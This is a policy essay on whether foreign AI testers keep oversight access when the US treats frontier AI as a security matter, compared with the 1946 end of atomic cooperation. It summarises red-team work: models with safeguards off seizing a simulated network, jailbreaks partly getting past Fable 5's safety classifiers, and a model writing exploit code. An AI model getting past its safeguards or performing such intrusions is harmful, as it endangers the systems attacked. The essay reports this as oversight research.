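# Whether foreign governments keep oversight access to frontier AI once the host state treats it as a national security project

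## What foreign oversight access is, and why it might end when it matters most

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States or China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says the two countries together have about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems. The host state is the state with legal authority over a frontier developer. Every other government has to judge the risks of models that foreign companies train under foreign law.

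Oversight access is a government's ability to test a model, or see information about it, to judge its capabilities, risks and safeguards. A few governments have some oversight access to models whose developers answer to another state, and Britain has the most. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does pre-deployment testing, which is testing by an outside body before a model's public release. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, told MPs in July 2026 that no other country outside the United States could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

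Foreign oversight matters more when the host state's own overseer is weak. The American testing centre, CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), is part of the Department of Commerce and has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If the centre found something alarming and kept quiet, the British institute might be the only other public body able to notice.

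Whether they would still be in that position depends on how the host state comes to regard the technology. Securitisation is the shift of a subject from ordinary politics and commerce to the rules and secrecy of national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that this shift narrows the group of people who make the decisions. That smaller group excludes foreign testers almost by definition.

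### What an overseer can receive

The most limited form of access is an interface through which a tester sends the model questions and tasks and records its responses. The tester uses the model much as a customer does, with its safeguards on. When the model refuses a dangerous task, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but little about whether the model could have done the task.

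For that reason, testers ask for a version without safeguards. UK AISI published the results of one such test in December 2026, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. The institute gave AI models a foothold on a simulated company network with several layers of protection and told them to take administrative control of the research systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The result overstates the danger to a well-guarded company, because the network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than the institute had intended. But with the safeguards on, the models might have refused the task repeatedly, and the test would then have shown very little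 about their capability.

A developer can also share internal documents and tools. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying "non-public tooling and safeguard details". A tester who knows how a filter works can target its weak points instead of guessing where they are.

Interviews with the developer's staff can reveal more, because staff can explain things that nobody wrote down, such as why the company dropped a safeguard or what it expects from the model still in training. The published agreements are vaguer about interviews. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), provides for "enhanced technical information exchange", including on signs that AI progress is accelerating, but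 it contains no right to question anyone.

Some of these kinds of access are riskier for the host than others. An interface gives a foreign government little that a paying customer lacks. A version without safeguards gives that government a working hacking tool, and internal documents could help a rival copy the model. Access can therefore shrink long before it ends. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the Business and Trade Committee, complained that UK AISI had only interim results on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the testing window was so short, and that it could not verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee what he called a "pretty full set of evaluations". Access was formally intact during the period both men were discussing.

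Use access, by contrast, is the ability to run a model for one's own purposes, such as finding flaws in one's own software. UK AISI had oversight access to the same two Anthropic models. It tested both before their launch in June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. A British company that ran Fable 5 to check its own code had use access. It lost that access days after the launch, when an American export order led Anthropic to switch off both models for every customer.

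Much of the alarm outside the United States in 2026 was about losing the use of frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski's warning that access can vanish "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances" refers mainly to access for businesses and cyber defenders. It applies only partly to oversight. A host state could cut off a million foreign customers and still admit twenty allied testers, whom it can vet and watch. It could also sell a model abroad while denying foreign governments access to the version without safeguards.

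### Voluntary agreement and statute

Oversight access rests on either voluntary agreement or statute. Under Britain's voluntary arrangement, UK AISI tests what developers choose to send. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel them. In the European Union, access is statutory. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, as RUSI summarises them, the AI Office can demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models, and can evaluate the models itself or through independent experts.

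The voluntary arrangement is the older of the two in practice, and it began as a political announcement. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety. He said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Five months later, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce's research and testing arm into the AI Safety Institute (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised before the summit to give the British testers pre-release access to their latest models.

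The government designed the new body to be unthreatening. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that it was not a regulator, would not label any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The Independent reported at the time that Sunak expected "binding requirements" eventually but thought the government should, for now, act quickly and without laws. Three years later, developers still have no binding obligations to the institute.

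In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* relayed a Politico report that three of the four major developers had not given the institute the agreed pre-release access to their latest models. This first breach was a matter of commercial convenience, not national security, and it came when no host state had shown much interest in blocking access.

Access improved after that. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that the institute had tested all the recent core models of the three leading American developers, though he left open whether this held for the first generation. The British government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and signed further memoranda with developers. The first, which IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* describes, covered public services. The Google DeepMind memorandum of December 2025 shows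 how little these agreements commit the parties to. It promises "priority technical access" for 36 months but doesn't state how long before release, to which version, or for how many testers, and it is, in its own words, "voluntary, not legally binding". Although Google DeepMind has the deepest roots in London of any frontier developer, the counterparty is an American company, Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

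### The argument in premises

The case for expecting such access to fail runs as follows.

1. A foreign government's oversight access depends on the host state's consent.
2. Consent costs the host little while frontier models are commercial products.
3. Greater capability raises the stakes of oversight, and it also raises the host's reasons for secrecy and control.
4. So access fails in the period when the stakes are highest.

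The first premise holds even though developers, not governments, sign the British agreements, because a developer can only keep a promise that its own government tolerates. The governments that met at Bletchley had already agreed to give the host priority. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they accepted a growing role in testing models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate", and planned to share results where they could do so safely. They also reserved the right of countries where companies deploy a model to protect their own citizens, but gave those countries no right of access to it. As the host government, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 not to share new models with UK AISI before release, a request that it reportedly reversed in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's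 testing of AI models* (2026).

The second premise is less open to dispute. As long as a model is a product like any other, foreign testers do skilled work for the developer at the British taxpayer's expense. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count dozens of vulnerabilities that the institute found through pre-deployment tests. The host also gives away nothing that it was guarding, so an American official in 2024 would have struggled to name a reason to object.

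The argument depends most on the third premise. The same development can be a reason to let foreign overseers in or to keep them out. In the earlier example of a model that can seize a protected network for $168, foreign governments need to know that the model exists and how well its safeguards hold, because their own hospitals and power grids could be attacked. The host can treat the same test result as a reason to stop foreigners from running the model with its safeguards off. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argues that governments increasingly treat frontier models as strategic assets rather than digital services. Her evidence includes Washington's request that OpenAI release GPT-5.6 first to a restricted group of partners. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, also argue that frontier models have become strategic assets, and they base their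 case for independent oversight on this change.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the host's reasons for secrecy also apply to an ally's testers and outweigh whatever the host gains from having them there. The Astra tests are evidence against a strong version of the argument. UK AISI had access to both models with their safeguards disabled, and published its results some six months after the June export order and two months after the reported reversal of the White House request. Up to that point, rising capability had disrupted British access without ending it. A defender of the argument can reply that the period it describes had barely begun. The evidence available in late 2026 cannot settle that disagreement.

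### Three routes, and where critics attack

Access could end in three ways. In the mildest, the state controls the model as a strategic asset. The developer stays private and keeps selling the model, but the state decides who may receive it, typically through an export control, which is a legal requirement to get a licence before giving listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. The US government can exempt a "trusted partner", a company or country that it allows to receive a restricted model. Nobody has published a single definition of the term, and RUSI regards it as a political designation used in place of a technical one.

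Classification legally restricts information to people the government has cleared to see it. Once the host classifies a model's design or test results, a developer's employee who briefs a foreign institute may commit a crime, even if the two governments are friendly. The third route is nationalisation, in which the state owns the developer, or a softer variant in which the state controls the developer without owning it. Either way, a foreign overseer that had an agreement with a private company has to deal with the state instead. The evidence for this route was thin in 2026. RUSI records that President Trump and other officials looked favourably on government stakes in AI companies, after the government had taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but a stake of that size falls far short of control.

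Supporters of statutory oversight dispute the first premise. They argue that the right to inspect comes from the overseer's own law, as a condition of selling in its market, and doesn't depend on the host's consent. The EU has built its system on this idea, and British politicians have pressed for something similar. After UK AISI found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Anthropic launched the model anyway, a member of the House of Lords asked the government to accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient at this level of capability". eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the government had still not announced mandatory testing by August 2026. The objection has some force against strategic-asset controls, because a developer under them still wants foreign customers. It is much weaker against classification or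 nationalisation, because European law has little power over a model that nobody offers for sale in Europe. Narayan also told MPs that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had yet obtained pre-deployment access by statute.

His own objection is to the third premise. He said Britain has its access through "capability, not statute", meaning that developers want the institute there because it is good at the work. If he is right, the host has more reason to keep skilled foreign testers, as well as more reason to shut them out, as models become more capable. The two testing bodies gave this some support on 23 July, after the June export order, when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Woodward and Rogoyski set out its findings on how far the model trailed the leading American ones in hacking tasks. Washington evidently still found British testers useful.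 But in the same answer Narayan called Britain's hold on the models "very tenuous". Being useful would help foreign testers most where the host can make exceptions, by licensing a partner or clearing a few foreigners, and least if the host decided that its own laboratories could do the work.

RUSI accepts that national security will play a part, but disputes that the conclusion follows from the third premise. Security services already have workable principles, such as need-to-know and time limits on access, and governments could agree on published standards for who may see a model, even if some details stay secret. Securitised access would then be narrower but governed by rules. RUSI concedes that timing is the weak point, because standards bodies often move more slowly than securitisation does. A host would have to agree to the standards while it still thought of the models as products.

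Other critics doubt that access matters so much. According to Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that testing means little without a legal power to block a release, which UK AISI lacks. If so, losing access would do little harm. Narayan's evidence is a partial answer, because UK AISI passes what it learns to the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can protect infrastructure whether or not anyone delays the launch. But he also told the committee that powerful open models from China were spreading beyond any British control, so the country could not rely on assessing models alone. That lowers the share of the total danger that access to American developers could cover.

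### The arithmetic of stakes

Overseers can have a good record of access and still provide poor protection. Suppose, using illustrative figures rather than estimates, that ordinary periods make up 90% of the time, with stakes of 1, and that the overseer sees 95% of what it should during them. In the other 10% of the time, the host state treats AI as a national security project, the stakes are 50, and the overseer sees 5% of what it should.

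| Period | Share of time | Stakes | Access | Time × stakes | Stakes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Securitised | 0.10 | 50 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.250 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 5.90 | 1.105 |

Access holds 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), but it covers only about 19% of the total when periods are weighted by their stakes (1.105 ÷ 5.90). An institute could therefore truthfully report a decade of nearly unbroken access despite having missed about four-fifths, by stakes, of what it was meant to observe.

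Suppose the host makes a credible commitment, a promise others can rely on because breaking it would hurt the host more than keeping it. Suppose this commitment raises access in securitised periods from 5% to 30%. The covered stakes in those periods rise from 0.25 to 5.00 × 0.30 = 1.50, the total becomes 2.355, and coverage reaches 2.355 ÷ 5.90, or about 40%. Perfect access in ordinary periods, with no change in securitised ones, would raise coverage from 18.7% to only 19.5%. On these numbers, a negotiator should give up a lot of access in ordinary periods for a modest guarantee against revocation, the withdrawal of access already given or promised, in securitised periods.

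The result depends heavily on the 50-to-1 ratio of stakes. At that ratio, securitised periods take up 10% of the time but account for 85% of the total stakes (5.00 ÷ 5.90). If the stakes in those periods were 5 instead of 50, coverage would be about 63% without any commitment. The result also depends on how long the securitised periods last. If they took up 2% of the time instead of 10%, with the stakes back at 50, coverage would be about half. The gap between 86% and 19% arises only because access is low when stakes are high, which is the third premise and the conclusion put into numbers. If access were 86% in both periods, coverage would be 86% whatever the stakes. In these terms, Narayan's objection is that the 5% figure for access during securitised periods is too pessimistic.

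The calculation also understates the value of access in the earlier period, because it ignores knowledge that carries over to the later one. A team that had tested the last commercial models would know something about their secret successors. But the calculation overstates the value of limited access by counting every kind of access alike. An overseer would learn far less from 30% access through an interface, a few days before release, than from the same share of the access that UK AISI had to the Astra models.

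## How the United States ended atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946

Britain has already lost access once to an American technology that Washington came to treat as a national asset. The two countries worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Britain had a written promise that the partnership would continue in peacetime. Less than a year after Hiroshima, President Truman signed an Act under which Americans could be imprisoned for continuing it. Britain did not regain full access until 1958.

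### What Roosevelt and Churchill promised

Britain was ahead of the United States at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and Britain passed its early findings to the Americans. By mid-1942 the American Manhattan Project had overtaken the British programme. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger of the two programmes. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, had already decided they could manage without British help, and in December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to restrict what Britain received. Britain retaliated by keeping its scientists at home, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. Sharing resumed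 only after Bush and Conant concluded in 1943 that a few British scientists could help with parts of the work.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. Under it, neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to tell third parties about "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project. Churchill let the American president set the terms for any post-war commercial benefits. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work and settle disputes about the agreement's text.

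The promise to share information was weakest for the design, construction and operation of large plants, which a country that wanted its own bomb most needed to understand. Members of the committee and their immediate advisers would exchange everything, and scientists working on the same problem would have "full and effective interchange", but information about the plants would be shared only under arrangements that the committee approved case by case. The agreement's stated purpose was to finish the bomb during "the present War", and it contained no undertaking to share information afterwards.

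The two leaders filled that gap in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's estate in New York, where they initialled an aide-mémoire, a short written record of a conversation. It provided that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, the United States could not leave without British consent, which is a far stronger promise than UK AISI has from any developer. The same document, which *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) reproduces in full, also rejected telling the world about the project and called for enquiries into whether the physicist Niels Bohr was leaking information to the Russians.

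### Promises that Congress had not seen

Both documents were executive agreements, which a president can make without Senate approval. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) shows that the Quebec Agreement took effect on the day it was signed, and lists no ratification by either side. Congress did not know the agreement existed. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first heard an oral summary of it on 12 May 1947, nine months after the McMahon Act became law. A Soviet agent, Ursula Kuczynski, had reported the terms to Moscow sixteen days after the signing. She probably learned them from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British side of the project.

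The Hyde Park promise was even more obscure. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. An Air Ministry unit had taken the photograph, and a "trusted officer" had flown it out. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, still questioned whether the document was genuine. The American original turned up years later among Roosevelt's papers, apparently filed by someone who thought "tube alloys" referred to naval guns or boilers. A promise that Washington then knew only from a British photograph was unlikely to restrain Roosevelt's successors.

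Truman renewed the promise in looser words. On 16 November 1945 he, the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and Mackenzie King of Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the Combined Policy Committee then tried to draft an agreement to replace the Quebec one. The American members objected that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter might oblige them to register it, and that publicity could upset the UN talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead, but the Americans answered that they would have to report that too. Secrecy had made the promise easy for Roosevelt to give, but the Americans now resisted a more formal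 agreement because they might have to make it public.

Meanwhile Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. American officials doubted that they should help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack in another war. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime programme voluntarily and was now entitled to the information it needed. Truman answered that the memorandum covered only basic scientific information. He wrote that if anyone had told him it meant help with building a plant, "I would not have signed the memorandum". Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons* reproduces his reply from a 1956 newspaper.

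Truman's reading had some basis, because a companion memorandum signed by Groves and Anderson limited full cooperation to basic research. Attlee also asked Mackenzie King to take a strong position on the disputed phrase, but King declined, according to a note in the U.S. State Department's files. The archive summary in *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) indicates that Truman received one more appeal after the Senate had passed a bill, evidently McMahon's.

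So the executive was already withholding what Britain most wanted before Congress required it to. Truman or a later president could have reversed that policy, but once the Act passed, only Congress could lift the ban.

### How the McMahon Act worked

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, passed the Senate without a recorded vote on 1 June 1946 and later passed the House by 265 votes to 79. Truman signed it on 1 August. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's plants, materials and technical information and became the exclusive owner of every plant large enough to produce material for a bomb. The Act also made it illegal to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing fissionable material outside the United States, so private American firms could not help Britain produce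 it.

Section 10 barred any exchange of information with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. Britain could do little to meet that condition, which depended on a system of world control that the UN was still discussing.

The same section created the category of "restricted data". Congress defined it as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data that the Commission had decided was safe to publish. Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but under the Act, information within the definition was secret from the moment it existed until an official released it. The definition applied no matter who had produced the information or where, which is why lawyers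 later described such information as "born secret". British scientists still working in American laboratories lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

Scientists restricted atomic information before the law did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before the government wanted such control. A scientific committee then screened papers, a civilian research council limited each worker to the information his task required, and the Army tightened the system further. Congress made the wartime controls permanent in what the history describes as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. The only other such statute to date is the 1954 version of the same Act. According to the history, years of secret work had made peacetime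 controls seem less strange to leading scientists than they would have before the war. That gradual acceptance is relevant to whether a state could impose similar secrecy on AI research.

The Act's penalties made no exception for allies. An American engineer who gave a British colleague a drawing of a plutonium plant to help the British programme would have acted with intent "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation", and could have received up to twenty years in prison. If he only had reason to believe that the drawing would give Britain an advantage, the maximum was ten years. The Act reserved death and life imprisonment for people who meant to injure the United States, but the threat of twenty years in prison was enough to stop an official from honouring a promise made at Hyde Park that he had never seen.

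Under Section 8, an international agreement could override the Act only if the United States had made it after the Act became law, and only if it was a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress". The Quebec and Hyde Park agreements met neither condition. Because a later statute could make them unlawful to perform, Congress did not have to repudiate them or even know about them.

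The clause requiring joint consent to end the partnership therefore did not protect Britain. The United States never asked for that consent, and the Quebec Agreement formally existed until 1948. In June 1947 a British representative complained to an American diplomat that the United States had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. According to the diplomat's telegram in the U.S. State Department's files, he replied that the legislation bound his government and prohibited a full exchange of information.

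### From the cut-off to the restoration

The Act took effect on 1 January 1947, and on 8 January a small committee of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. The Act was one of several causes of that decision. Churchill's government had told Bush and Stimson as early as July 1943 that it wanted nuclear weapons after the war, and ministers in 1947 also feared American isolationism and the loss of Britain's rank as a great power. But without American information, Britain would have to solve many of the engineering problems again by itself.

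Britain still had uranium to bargain with. An interim arrangement of July 1946 split new ore equally between the two countries. Stocks piled up in Britain, which could not yet use them, while the larger American programme ran short. Washington reopened negotiations in late 1947. According to Arneson, its aims included running down the British stockpile and securing a satisfactory share of the ore from the Belgian Congo.

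When Congress's Joint Committee learned in May 1947 that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs, its members were outraged and pressed Truman to remove it. The agreement of 7 January 1948, known as the *modus vivendi*, ended the veto by replacing the Quebec Agreement, which contained it. Britain received exchanges of information in nine agreed areas, as far as each country's laws allowed.

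Arneson records that the United States afterwards consistently obtained most of the available uranium ore. He also concedes that it shared less information than Britain would have liked, and calls the 1946 Act the "inhibiting factor". Uranium was probably Britain's best bargaining chip, but American negotiators could not offer information in return that US law forbade them to disclose.

In a September 1949 poll, 72 per cent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England, and in 1950 Fuchs was exposed as a Soviet spy. Congress loosened the restrictions slightly in October 1951 with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed certain restricted data to be shared with other nations, subject to a presidential determination and notice to the Joint Committee.

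Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. Ministers hoped the test would persuade Washington to restore the partnership, but the United States set off its first hydrogen device a month later and was again years ahead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 went further than the 1951 amendment and permitted cooperation on peaceful uses, but that provision expressly excluded data on the design or fabrication of weapons (U.S. Code, *Control of Information*).

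Britain successfully tested its own hydrogen bomb design in November 1957. Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The agreement came into force on 4 August, almost six years after Britain's first bomb, and allowed them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Harold Macmillan, then prime minister, called it "the Great Prize". Access was still conditional. Under the official text on govinfo, the President may share military atomic data only with a nation that is making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence, and only if he finds that sharing it poses no unreasonable risk.

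### Whether an overseer would fare the same

The case is a flawed precedent for foreign oversight of AI because Britain wanted to build the bomb, not to check how dangerous it was. Sharing plant designs would have saved Britain years of work and created another nuclear power, so the United States had a good deal to lose. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a protected network doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. The United States could therefore admit British AI testers today without contradicting its refusal of Attlee in 1946.

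The 1946 law, however, did not distinguish between oversight and know-how. It defined restricted data by subject, regardless of why a foreigner wanted the information. A British inspector who asked for technical data on an American plutonium plant purely to assess the risk of an accident would have faced the same prohibition as a bomb designer. The distinction would help foreign AI testers only if the people writing the rules chose to recognise it.

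The consent clause was the nearest thing to oversight in the Quebec Agreement, because it gave Britain a say in the use of the weapon. Washington respected it once, when a British member of the Combined Policy Committee formally agreed on 4 July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan. The clause survived the McMahon Act, which dealt with materials and information and left the use of weapons to the President. It ended in 1948 because American legislators had learned of it and would not accept it. Their reaction weakens the view that Britain's only mistake was secrecy. If Congress had known of the agreements in 1946, it might have made an exception for Britain, but it might equally have demanded an end to the British veto that year.

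Changes in American need explain Britain's access to atomic work better than changes in secrecy do. The Manhattan Project was among the most secret undertakings of the war, yet British scientists worked inside it and four of them led groups at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, so secrecy alone did not shut foreigners out. The Americans stopped sharing in the winter of 1942–43, when they thought they didn't need the British, and resumed when they thought they did. After Japan surrendered, they again saw little to gain from sharing. The case gives some support to Narayan's view that capability secures access, even when the work is secret.

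The United States also had reason to be cautious. By the time Congress voted, the defection of the Soviet cipher clerk Igor Gouzenko had led to the conviction of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied while working at the joint laboratory in Montreal. Fuchs did more damage to Britain's reputation, but his exposure in 1950 can explain only why access was slow to return. Nunn May and Fuchs both held official positions in the allied project. Admitting only a few vetted foreign testers to an AI laboratory reduces the risk of espionage but does not remove it, and one discovered spy could end access for all of them.

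Britain regained American atomic cooperation in 1958, which is the most encouraging part of this history for an ally but also the hardest to copy. Macmillan could offer a working hydrogen bomb and a military alliance. British nuclear scientists had built on what they learned during the war, and their tests showed Washington what they could do without its help. An AI testing institute that lost access could keep its staff and methods, but its knowledge of the newest models would go out of date. The McMahon Act took effect eleven and a half years before the 1958 agreement, and in even a fraction of that time the institute would miss several generations of models.

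## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cut all foreigners off from two of the most capable AI models then available by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic. Ending atomic cooperation with Britain had required an act of Congress. Lutnick's order lasted 18 days. Graylin and Rosenwasser, in the online journal Lawfare, call it the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

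### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and the company gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

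Fable's safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block anything resembling help with a cyberattack. A "jailbreak" is a way of prompting the model that gets past such safeguards. It is called narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a wide range. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. But UK AISI had made progress towards one. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses), wrote that they had extracted malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack,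 SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

A different finding appears to have led to the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that from then on the company needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

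The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. A member of the House of Lords gave nearly the same figure four days after the letter, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. The figure is plausible but not well established, because neither of Anthropic's two accounts mentions a deadline and HSF Kramer's article confuses Mythos 5 with an earlier model. Anthropic did act fast, turning both models off for every user by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

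Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the letter did not require, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

Britain immediately sought an exemption. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, which attributes the phrase to an unnamed source. President Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the sidelines of the G7 summit in France, according to RUSI, but the ban stayed in force.

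Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a second letter, on 26 June, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption covered a list of named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic describes the recipients as American organisations. Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Commerce could name and vet every recipient of Mythos 5, which it could not do for the public.

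In the second step, on 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

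Foreign access to Mythos 5 returned less smoothly. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international Glasswing partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but didn't say whether that included those partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

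### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. "Technology" in the regulations includes information, and under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This is how an export order could stop a foreign engineer in San Francisco from using her own employer's model.

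BIS usually adds something to the control list by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on named exports as soon as the company receives it. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter. He explained that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments (S&P Global 2026). This matters to allied governments because the State Department, which handles relations with them, had no formal say, and they had no draft rule to object to.

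Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that authorises interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The order applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, so even a British tester in London needed a licence. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says no earlier order had used these grounds to require licences for all foreigners.

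A second difficulty is that it isn't obvious what Anthropic was exporting. When a tester in London sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and returns a text answer. The model's weights, the billions of numbers someone would need to run their own copy, stay on the server. Rozenshtein considers three things Commerce might have been controlling: the weights, the answers, or access to the running model.

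The models' weights fit export law best, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and have little effect on ordinary customers, who never receive them. It is less clear whether the law covers the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so working attack code might qualify, but help with a spreadsheet would not. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify which controlled items Fable or Mythos was supposedly needed for.

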